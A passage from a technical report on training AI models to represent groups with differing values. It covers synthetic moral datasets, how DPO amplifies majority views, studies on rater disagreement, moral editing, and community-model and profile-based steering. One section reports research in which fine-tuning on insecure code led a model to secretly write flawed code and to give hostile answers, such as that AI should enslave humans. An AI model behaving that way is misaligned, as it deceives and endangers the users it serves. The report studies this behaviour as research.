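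These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would notice, because the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. The participants also weren't representative. Of the 68 from India, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

The wording of the question also limits the result, because a response can be typical of a country without being what its people want to hear. The researchers also asked which response fitted participants' own values, but they analysed only the question about the country because they thought so few people couldn't represent a population. One Japanese participant wrote that the country as a whole emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model that does well on this test may have learned how people see their country more than what they value themselves.

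### What an invented scenario adds and loses

One of PLURAL's published examples was written for a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In it, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response firmly advises against it because she could lose her job, and says she should report the danger through official channels instead.

In the survey, the woman presumably said something much shorter about unofficial strikes. She may think they are wrong, or fear being fired. She may never have pictured a dangerous factory, where she might join the strike. The model added both the danger and the reasons, and a second stage then made the argument more convincing. Similarly, a model could turn a Group 2 member's general support for looking after parents into a rejection of all care homes.

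There is good evidence that people's general answers about their values poorly predict their priorities in particular cases. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a standard values questionnaire and also ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted how participants would order a pair of values in those situations only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Priorities also changed with the topic. On average, people ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but did the reverse when making personal life choices. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* reports that leading language models also did poorly, predicting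 people's judgements in new cases from their survey statements with only 55–65% accuracy.

PLURAL targets national averages, in which random mistakes about individuals partly cancel out, but mistakes in the same direction don't. Yao and colleagues found that when models played members of a community, their answers varied less than real people's and tended to be closer to those of adults under 45 than those of older people. Such a bias would be especially damaging in a dataset about elderly parents.

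Leaving out scenarios altogether can also cause problems. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models directly on survey answers from ten cultures and tested how well each could judge what people in every culture find offensive. Ideally, the version trained on a culture's data would be the best judge for that culture, but for one Llama model it scored on average only 76% as high as the best version. Adding short accounts of local norms in everyday situations raised this to 89%, though two other models improved by only about two points. Training on survey answers alone also lowered the Llama model's score on factual questions from 45.4 to 42.8.

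Scenarios help, but it matters who writes and interprets them. Yao and colleagues let participants select the situations, rank the relevant values, write a response and list responses to avoid. Participants did this twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected. This is much slower than PLURAL's method, but it removes the need for a model to predict what a person would say about a situation such as a factory strike. A sensible compromise is to use synthetic examples for breadth and have people write or judge the cases where the groups are most likely to disagree.

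Synthetic data also preserves views that a developer may not want to teach. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left the survey's values unchanged, so if a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to jobs than women, the models wrote examples defending that position. This suits research into what people believe, but a developer training an adviser has to apply its fixed limits first and should record what it removed.

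### Merging older moral datasets

A developer can also reuse existing data. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged ETHICS, UniMoral (moral dilemmas) and Social Chemistry 101 (everyday social rules) into a dataset of 421,662 samples. The sources used different labels. Some recorded whether an act was right under a theory such as utilitarianism, and others rated it against "moral foundations" such as care or loyalty.

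Zeng and Mai trained two small models to predict the missing labels, then used templates written by GPT-5.2 to turn the data into instructions and responses. The first model was fairly reliable, scoring 0.91 out of 1 overall but only 0.79 on commonsense morality. The second chose the correct rating on a five-point scale only 54% of the time, but was within one point 96% of the time.

Merging datasets can also remove disagreement. Zeng and Mai discarded every UniMoral rating of 3 out of 5 to get clear yes-or-no labels, but someone torn between duty and choice might well give that rating. ETHICS had already excluded contested scenarios. A model trained on the merged dataset may therefore learn ordinary moral judgements well but get little help with the care-home question.

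They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on different mixtures of this data and general instructions. Its average score on general tasks rose from 68.5 to about 71 whatever the mixture. A second test checked whether the values the model endorsed matched the actions it chose:

| Share of moral data | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8485 |
| 10% | 0.8521 |
| 40% | 0.8486 |
| 70% | 0.8378 |
| 100% | No usable answers |

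Zeng and Mai ran each mixture only once, so the small advantage at 10% could easily be chance. Their test also measures consistency whatever the values are, so a model that always sided with Group 1 could score as well as one that always sided with Group 2. The failure at 100% is more informative. The model trained only on moral data couldn't produce answers in the required format, which is a good reason to keep general examples in the mix, as PALMS did with its 70 broad questions.

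### One example for each care-home group

Suppose a user writes: "My mother is 81 and has fallen twice this year. I work full time, and a good care home nearby has a room. She says she'll go along with whatever I decide. Would it be wrong to move her there?" A writer could give each group the following preferred response:

| Group | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Group 1, individual choice first | "No, and the choice is yours. Your mother has left it to you, and your health and work count too. Loving a parent doesn't oblige you to be her carer. Visit the home together, ask what she would miss most, and agree on a trial month so that she can come back if she's unhappy." |
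| Group 2, duty to parents first | "Yes, it would be wrong while you have other options. Your mother cared for you when you couldn't manage alone, and it's your turn now. She may be agreeing only to spare you trouble. Ask what a daytime carer would cost, whether relatives can share the week, and whether she could move in with you." |

Each response is 55 words long, takes a clear position and ends with practical advice. This uniformity matters because people often prefer a response for reasons unrelated to its values. Yao and colleagues examined feedback on value-laden and controversial conversations in PRISM and found that 11.4% of explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

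In a preference dataset, each group's preferred response can serve as the other group's rejected one. The two examples then contain the same text with the order reversed, so each needs a label naming its group. Without labels, the examples would train the model to prefer opposite responses to the same question. If the developer wants the model to present the range of views, a writer should instead combine both groups' arguments in a single answer.

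Each group needs more than one example because its members don't all reason alike. Some in Group 2 would speak of love or faith instead of repayment, and some in Group 1 would put the mother's choice ahead of her child's. The writer should also change the facts of the case until the group's answer changes. If the mother needed a nurse day and night, much of Group 2 might accept the care home, and an example showing this would stop the model from learning a caricature of the group's views.

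### A checklist before training

1. **Record the source and the consent.** Every example should lead back to a judgement, a survey answer or a named principle, with a note of whether a person or a model wrote the text. Someone who answered a social survey may not have agreed to help train a commercial chatbot, so the developer should check what the consent covers.

2. **Have group members review the examples.** Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 random examples themselves and found that 98% matched the survey answers. With only 50 checked, the true error rate could still be around 10%, or tens of thousands of examples. If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n examples, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so 300 clean examples put it at about 1%. The reviewers should belong to the group, since *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) warns that a convincing average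 can hide failures and that claims about a group need validation in that group. Members can also help earlier. For *LIVS*, a dataset for training image models on public spaces, researchers spent two years working with 30 community organisations, whose 634 concepts became six criteria for judging images.

3. **Remove duplicates.** Agarwal and colleagues compared questions written for similar people and found that only 3.3% of pairs were very close in meaning. Software can find repeated scenarios this way, but reviewers should also look for repeated arguments. Fifty different families with the same reason for rejecting a care home teach the model one reason fifty times.

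4. **Look for stereotypes.** Reviewers should read a group's examples together, because a pattern may be invisible in any single one. If nearly every user who puts duty first is a religious woman from a village, the model may learn to assume the view from the description. PLURAL's small audit also turned up plain mistakes, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

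5. **Check the balance.** The number of examples per group should follow from the aim: equal numbers might suit a model that presents both views, and a 60–40 split one that matches the population. Length, tone, factual accuracy and practical help should be similar for every group.

6. **Hold back some questions for testing.** The developer should set aside whole scenarios, not random rows. If four of the five examples written from one survey answer go into training and the fifth into the test, the model may pass by recognising a close relative. Some test questions should come from outside the process altogether, as GLOBE's dimensions did for PLURAL.

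7. **Keep a version history.** *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) points out that synthetic answers depend on the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so a check of one procedure doesn't carry over to another. The developer should save all four, along with every later edit, and publish the examples where it can. OpenAI's data policy kept 70 of the 80 PALMS examples private, so outsiders can't look there for the source of the new biases.

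8. **Keep a record of disagreement.** As with principles that come out of deliberation, the dataset should show how many reviewers objected to an example and why. Discarding such disagreement may also make training less effective. In Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, preserving raters' disagreement reduced toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did.

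## Fine-tuning one model on several groups' judgements

The simplest way to use the finished dataset is to train one model on everyone's judgements together. DPO is a common method for this, but with the settings developers usually choose, it can produce a model that gives almost everyone the majority's answer, even when the majority among raters was modest.

### The DPO loss

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one comparison as

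L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Training minimises the average of L over all the comparisons. The terms are:

- **x** is the prompt, **y_w** is the response the rater preferred, and **y_l** is the response the rater rejected.
- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the model in training writes response y to prompt x.
- **π_ref(y | x)** is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
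- **log(π / π_ref)** is positive if the response has become more likely since training began, and negative if it has become less likely.
- **σ(z)** is the Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers y_w.
- **β** is a penalty setting. A high β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a low β lets it move far away. It has nothing to do with the β that Gölz and colleagues used for how reliably people choose.

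Training on each comparison makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The update is strongest when the model ranks the two responses wrongly, and it weakens as the model learns to rank them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 58 to 1

Suppose the developer of the care-home model collects only comparisons between A and B. All of Group 1's raters (60% of all raters) choose A, all of Group 2's (40%) choose B, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. The reference model writes the two responses equally often.

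Let q be the share of raters that the model predicts will choose A. Each comparison that A won pushes the model toward A with a strength proportional to 1 − q. Each comparison that B won pushes it toward B with a strength proportional to q. The pushes cancel when

0.6 × (1 − q) = 0.4 × q

The best fit is therefore q = 0.6, which is exactly how the raters split. But q isn't the probability of writing A. If the trained model writes A R times as often as B, the loss makes q equal to σ(β × log R), and so

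R = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 1, R is 1.5 and the model keeps the 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, R is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model writes A more than 98% of the time. With a low β, a large change in the probabilities counts as only a slight preference, so training has to change them a lot to represent a 60–40 split.

The table shows how often the best-fitting model writes A for other majorities:

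| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the same formula holds for RLHF, and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Judgements from a divided public can therefore produce a model that gives the same answer nearly every time, even if every rater answers honestly and the developer counts every judgement equally.

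Removing the penalty would make this worse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a model trained to maximise reward without any penalty gives only the majority's answer, even when opinion is split 51–49.

### When the best fit is a poor guide

A real training run may stop before it reaches the best fit. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that β also scales the gradient. At β = 0.1 the first gradients are a tenth as large as at β = 1, even though the model has ten times as far to move on a logarithmic scale, so a short run could leave A well below 98%.

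Training can also go further than the formula suggests. If every recorded choice between two responses favours the same one, the loss keeps falling as that response becomes more likely. This happens when only one rater judges each pair, or when the developer replaces a 60–40 vote with the single label "A wins". *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) warns that β can fail to restrain DPO because DPO's implied rewards become infinite.

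The result also depends on how often the reference model already writes each response. Suppose 60% of raters preferred C to A, but the reference model wrote C once for every 1,000 times it wrote A. At β = 0.1, training would make C 58 times as common relative to A, and the model would still write it only about 5% of the time. This could realistically happen to traditional views, which models seldom express. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model rarely writes.

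The choice of comparisons can change which response wins. If raters compare all three responses equally often, B gets the slightly higher Borda-style score. Even with that small lead, DPO at β = 0.1 would train the model to write B about 21 times as often as A.

### Keeping the minority's answer

Amplifying the majority is sometimes right. For example, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but shouldn't state it as fact half the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this was probably random error. Like a majority vote, amplification removes such errors, but it also removes sincere disagreement.

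Amplification can also help a model that is meant to present several views. If 70% of raters prefer Response D, which gives each group's best case, to Response A, then at β = 0.1 the model will write D about 4,800 times as often as A, so nearly every user will see both sides. Amplification is harmful when all the candidate responses take sides, or when the model is supposed to match a population's answers.

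A developer who wants to match a population could raise β to 1, but this also preserves whatever preference the reference model had. Slocum and colleagues propose a method with two settings. β controls the pull of the reference model, and a new setting, α, controls how varied the responses are. For the 60–40 split, the best fit becomes

R = R_ref^(β/α) × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/α)

Here R_ref is the reference model's probability of writing A divided by its probability of writing B. If R_ref is 10, ordinary DPO with β = 1 trains a model to write A 94% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the figure is 65%, much closer to the raters' 60%.

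In tests on a small Mistral model, this method produced more varied responses than DPO with extra randomness, and it lost less quality. Quality still fell at high values of α, which makes an exact 60–40 model harder to train than to define. Slocum and colleagues got the best results somewhere between ordinary DPO and a proportional split.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty that makes the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences. The penalty would need to be limited to questions without a single correct answer, so someone has to identify those questions first. In principle, training on finished answers needs no such penalty, since the best-fitting model gives each answer as often as it appears in the dataset.

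### What Ali and colleagues tested

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on real raters' judgements, varying who the raters were and how the data represented their disagreements. They took prompts about gender from collections of hostile, biased or otherwise risky questions. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

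Each of the 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

Some groups rated the responses differently from others:

| Raters compared | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
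|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Black with White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

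Ali and colleagues say the top row shows that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the supplement shows that these figures are odds ratios. So if half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Raters in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven uncensored models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the new responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as 0 or 1. The groups' feedback led to small differences:

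- Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters'.

In the last two results, models trained on feedback from Black and conservative raters scored lower on emotional awareness, even though these raters saw more of it in the original responses. This is possibly because feedback from raters who already find most responses emotionally aware changes the model less.

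### Five ways of handling disagreement

The largest differences came from how the researchers handled disagreement. They built five versions of the toxicity data and compared the trained models with the untrained ones:

| Version of the data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
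| Pick one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

However, the poor result for full consensus may simply reflect a lack of data. According to the supplement, requiring consensus left fewer examples. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so only around 260 would have remained. Keeping every rating gave up to 5,475 judgements, while averaging, majority voting and picking one rater all left one label per response.

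Dataset size is a weaker explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both methods start from the same responses and give each one a single label. Averaging also removes individual disagreement as completely as voting does, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come from using more of the information in the ratings, whether or not minority views are preserved.

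Majority voting did little better than picking one rater, probably because of ties. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, and the "majority" label is then one of them chosen at random.

### Rating scales and training methods

A similar problem affects the comparison of rating scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. The researchers made the coarser versions by converting the five-point ratings, and they dropped every neutral rating from the binary version, so it had less data as well as less detail. The experiment also can't show how people would have answered if offered only two choices.

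Finally, Ali and colleagues compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and training favours those that score above the set's average. The table shows the changes from the untrained models:

| Training | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity ratings | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional-awareness ratings | about −0.146 | +0.083 |
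| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO was far more effective than GRPO on the same amount of data. But GRPO needs a score for each new response, and the raters had judged only the old ones, so its poor result may be due more to the scores in this experiment than to the method. The DPO model trained on both kinds of ratings reduced toxicity less than the one trained on toxicity ratings alone.

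### Lower toxicity is not fidelity to a group

The study measures how training changes two qualities of a model's responses, but not whether the model represents the people whose judgements it was trained on. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a model that learned men's judgements perfectly could score as more toxic by women's standards. For the same reason, the method that reduces toxicity most may not be the most faithful to any group's judgements. A direct test would be to have members of each group rate the trained models' responses.

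GPT-4o-mini's scoring is a particular concern. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time. Random errors would largely cancel out, but if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of White or liberal raters, models trained on those raters' feedback will score better for that reason alone.

Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A model trained on "women's feedback" therefore combines many conflicting judgements, and DPO can amplify the majority view within a group, as it can across a whole population.

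The researchers also had the models give their single most likely response to each prompt. This makes the results reproducible, but it hides any minority answers the models had learned. Even a model that had perfectly learned a 60–40 split between answers A and B would answer A every time.

The sample and topic also limit the results. About 54% of the participants were liberal or leaned liberal, 19% were conservative or leaned conservative, and only 4% were over 60. All the prompts were about gender, and many were crude or insulting. Toxicity is a natural measure for replies to such prompts, but it might not distinguish Responses A, B and C, which could all be polite. The study is good evidence that choices about data processing affect a trained model, but it offers only weak evidence about how to represent groups that disagree on a serious moral question.

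### Whether narrow moral training spreads

Training a model on family dilemmas may also change its answers about work, religion or the law. Ali and colleagues tested for one kind of side effect, whether the choice of group to rate one trait affects another trait. They found no significant difference in emotional awareness between models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings, or in toxicity between models trained on emotional-awareness ratings from different political or ethnic groups.

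This null result applies only to the differences between groups. In the comparison of training methods, models trained only on toxicity also became more emotionally aware, and those trained only on emotional awareness became less toxic, so training on one quality clearly affected the other. The differences between groups did not detectably carry over, but they were under 0.05 even on the quality the groups had rated, and any smaller side effect would have been hard to find.

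Training on a narrow task can have much broader effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no explanation. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that an unhappy spouse hire a hitman. The rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

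In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. Training may teach the model to behave like an assistant that would secretly harm a user.

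*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) helps explain why the behaviour isn't confined to one subject. Models can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the broad effect, which is a reason not to rely on intuition about where moral training will spread.

Several differences could explain why Ali and colleagues saw no comparable effect. They trained models to be less toxic, used fairly small models and measured only two qualities. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained on harmful examples, asked about subjects far from those examples and found the effect much weaker in less capable models. They also cite research that found broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice in models with as few as 500 million parameters, so small models can show the effect too.

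A sincere moral view is very different from sabotaged code. The Group 2 response that recommends a daytime carer shows concern for both the mother and her child, and nothing in these experiments suggests that training on it would make a model malicious. An example that shamed the user or concealed a serious risk to the mother would be more worrying. Milder kinds of spread are also possible, since even the well-meant PALMS answers introduced new biases. A model trained on duty to parents might become more deferential to authority in general, or expect more sacrifice from daughters than from sons.

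Mixing in ordinary examples probably helps prevent broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that in one follow-up study, insecure code caused broad misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the examples. Further training on a small number of harmless examples also notably reduced this misalignment, even when those examples came from a different subject. Stopping training early is less promising, because the model was still improving at the narrow task when the broad misalignment appeared.

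### Editing one moral judgement at a time

If broad training has unpredictable effects, a developer might prefer to change individual judgements. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested such edits with over 1,200 short statements based on deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. GPT-4 generated most of the material. Each edit replaced a common judgement with an unusual one. For example, a model that associated cheating in an exam with "dishonesty" had to associate it with "creativity".

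They compared five methods, mainly on GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019:

- **Fine-tuning** changed one chosen layer of the model.
- **LoRA** trained small add-on components and left the original model intact.
- **ROME** calculated a specific change to the numbers in one layer.
- **SERAC** stored the edits separately and sent matching questions to a second model.
- **IKE** put examples of the new judgement into the prompt.

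The scores run from 0 to 1. They show how often the new judgement appeared in the edited sentence, in sentences that described the action differently, and in sentences that changed the linking words:

| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Linking words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
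| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Every method except basic fine-tuning could install the new phrase, but ROME often failed when the same action was worded differently. An edit that worked for "moving a parent into a care home" might fail for "finding Mum a place at Oakfield". LoRA, which is also a form of fine-tuning, gave the best results overall, so the basic method's poor score doesn't show that fine-tuning works poorly in general.

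Ripa and Davies also tested each edit on ten similar prompts where the original judgement should still have applied. The average change in probability was below 0.003 for every editing method, but they doubt that their prompts and testing method were good enough to show that the edits left these other judgements unchanged. Their first version of the test gave identical scores for every editing method. The later version compared word probabilities, and an unusual word may have had a probability near zero both before and after the edit.

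The edits also fell short of changing a moral judgement. Someone can think cheating in an exam is creative and still think it is wrong, so a model that completes the sentence with "creativity" may give a student the same advice as before. The test did not look for effects on distant subjects either, where Betley and colleagues found theirs.

A developer can check whether the effects of training spread to other topics by training a second model on the same number of examples about morally neutral family matters, such as planning a holiday or choosing a phone for a parent. The developer can then ask both models questions that are progressively less like the training data: other care-home cases, duties to children and siblings, honesty at work, and plainly harmful requests. If only the model trained on moral examples changes its answers about honesty at work, the moral content probably caused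 the change.

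## Serving the groups separately with modules, profiles and steering

The most direct way to serve the two care-home groups separately is to train one model on Group 1's examples and another on Group 2's, much as Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five countries. Neither group can then outvote the other, although DPO can still amplify the majority view within each group.

Training a full model for every group is also expensive. Cheaper designs keep one main model and give it extra input with each question, such as comments from small models of each community, an instruction to follow certain values, or a written profile of the user.

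### Small models that represent communities

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, attached six small "community models" to a larger main model. They made each one by fine-tuning a Mistral model with seven billion parameters on news or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right of politics. Every community model writes a comment on the user's question. The next step depends on the aim:

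1. **Presenting the range of views.** The main model receives all the comments and summarises them in one response.
2. **Answering from a named standpoint.** The main model picks the comment that best reflects the standpoint and bases its response on it.
3. **Matching a population.** The main model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

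Suppose the main model gives Response A a probability of 90% when given a comment from Group 1's model and 20% when given one from Group 2's. If the groups have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the system gives A a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

The developer never has to retrain the main model, so this works even with a company's closed model, as long as the third mode can read its answer probabilities. With ChatGPT as the main model, the 2024 results were:

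| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT told to reflect diverse views | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a named value supports an action | 60.0% correct | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Predicting an American group's most common survey answer | 53.1% correct | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from countries' survey answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

Responses that presented a range of views covered about 29% of the values listed for each situation, compared with 19% for the best alternative. Human judges also compared them with responses from ChatGPT when it was told to reflect diverse views, and found them more pluralistic in 63% of comparisons and less pluralistic in 17%.

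The design also lets a developer add a community later. The original six models improved the match with survey answers most for the United States and least for Nigeria. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance from survey answers for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, without worsening results for unrelated communities. This is useful, though a single model represents a whole continent very coarsely.

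One weakness is that the main model selects which of the community models' comments to use. On average, only 51% of the comments appeared in the final response, and 34% of the response's sentences contained nothing from them. Even if a developer built an excellent model of Group 2, its comments might never reach users.

### Agents trained on separate moral values

In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues at IBM (2024) trained one model per moral value instead of one per community. They fine-tuned five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model to favour care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity respectively, using a classifier for each value to supply the reward.

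A sixth model then combines the five agents' answers. It also receives the question and the user's moral profile, a list of numbers showing how strongly the user holds each value. For someone in Group 2, the profile might have high numbers for loyalty and authority, so the combined answer should draw more on the agents for those two values. The team trained this model on about 91,000 examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies and human annotations.

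The share of answers that each agent's own classifier accepted rose from 75% to 97% for care and from 74% to 98% for loyalty. But the same classifiers had supplied the rewards, so these figures don't show that a person would find the answers more caring or loyal.

The evidence for the combined system is weaker. Dognin and colleagues measured how many words and phrases its answers shared with the replies in the corpus, so "The move is wrong" and "The move is not wrong" would score as nearly identical. The system beat several other models on this measure, but it was the only one they had trained to reproduce those replies. When they had an ordinary Llama model combine the five agents' answers, it did worse than a Llama model given only a few examples. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that combining moral agents helps.

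### Steering one model by its values

A single model can serve several groups if it responds well to a description of their values. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, turned this into a calculation. A language model first scores every candidate response on each moral attribute, after reading five similar examples with known scores. Software then chooses the response whose scores are closest to the user's target:

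distance = √( Σ (score − target)² )

Suppose a member of Group 2 wants loyalty at 1.0 and liberty at 0.3. With invented scores, the method would choose C:

| Response | Loyalty | Liberty | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The gains were modest. On questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a small Llama model picked the right one of two responses 58.1% of the time with this method and 55.1% when the researchers described the target in the prompt instead. Random guessing would score 50%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 58.9%, although it did much better than the small model on a separate test about qualities such as helpfulness and length.

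The method is slower than plain prompting, but a developer can store the scores and reuse them for any number of users. It also reduces the model's own bias. Models that chose responses directly favoured those with high moral scores, even when the target called for low ones. But the method only selects from existing responses, so it can't help Group 2 if they are all versions of A.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon et al., 2026) tested whether models can express a value at a requested strength. The researchers gave ten models 500 prompts and told them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects each of 32 values. A judge model then ranked each response among texts of known strength, which produced a score from −10 to 10. The researchers chose ranking because direct ratings were unstable. Different models disagreed about whether a text supported or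 opposed a value in 48% of cases with direct ratings and 29% with ranking.

Of the ten models, Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 shifted strongly in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet moved little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. Conformity was hard to change in any model. That could be a problem for Group 2, since some of its members probably want the model to express respect for family expectations.

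Combining values was even harder. When the researchers set five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the result. A strong emphasis on universal concern for others could even reduce conformity when the researchers prompted for more conformity. A user who writes "duty comes first, but my own life matters too" may therefore get an answer almost entirely about duty.

Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of a survey's data, then used them to predict each group's most common answers. They compared the profiles with a prompt that only named the group, and with Modular Pluralism:

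| Main model | Group named in prompt | Modular Pluralism | Value profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

Modular Pluralism improved ChatGPT's predictions in 2024 but did worse than a plain prompt in tests by Kim and colleagues. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the gap is large. Newer main models may already contain more information about these groups than the small community models do, so the community models' comments may make their predictions worse. The profiles' advantage over a plain prompt is smaller and less consistent. For Phi-4, the profiles raised accuracy on religious groups from 44.5% to 57.4% but lowered it on regional groups from 60.3% to 57.2%.

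### Written profiles of individuals

A profile can also describe one person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a model read some of a rater's past judgements and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict that rater's other judgements. For the care home, a profile might read: "Believes children owe their parents daily care, but accepts professional help when a parent's health requires it." The label "Group 2" would not show that this person accepts professional help in some cases.

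To measure how useful a profile is, the researchers compared prediction errors with and without it. If H is the average error (on a scale that penalises confident mistakes heavily), then

information in the profile = H(no information) − H(profile)

They calculated the same quantity for the past judgements themselves. On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in the judgements. Demographic details added little, except in a political survey where party and ideology predicted people's answers well.

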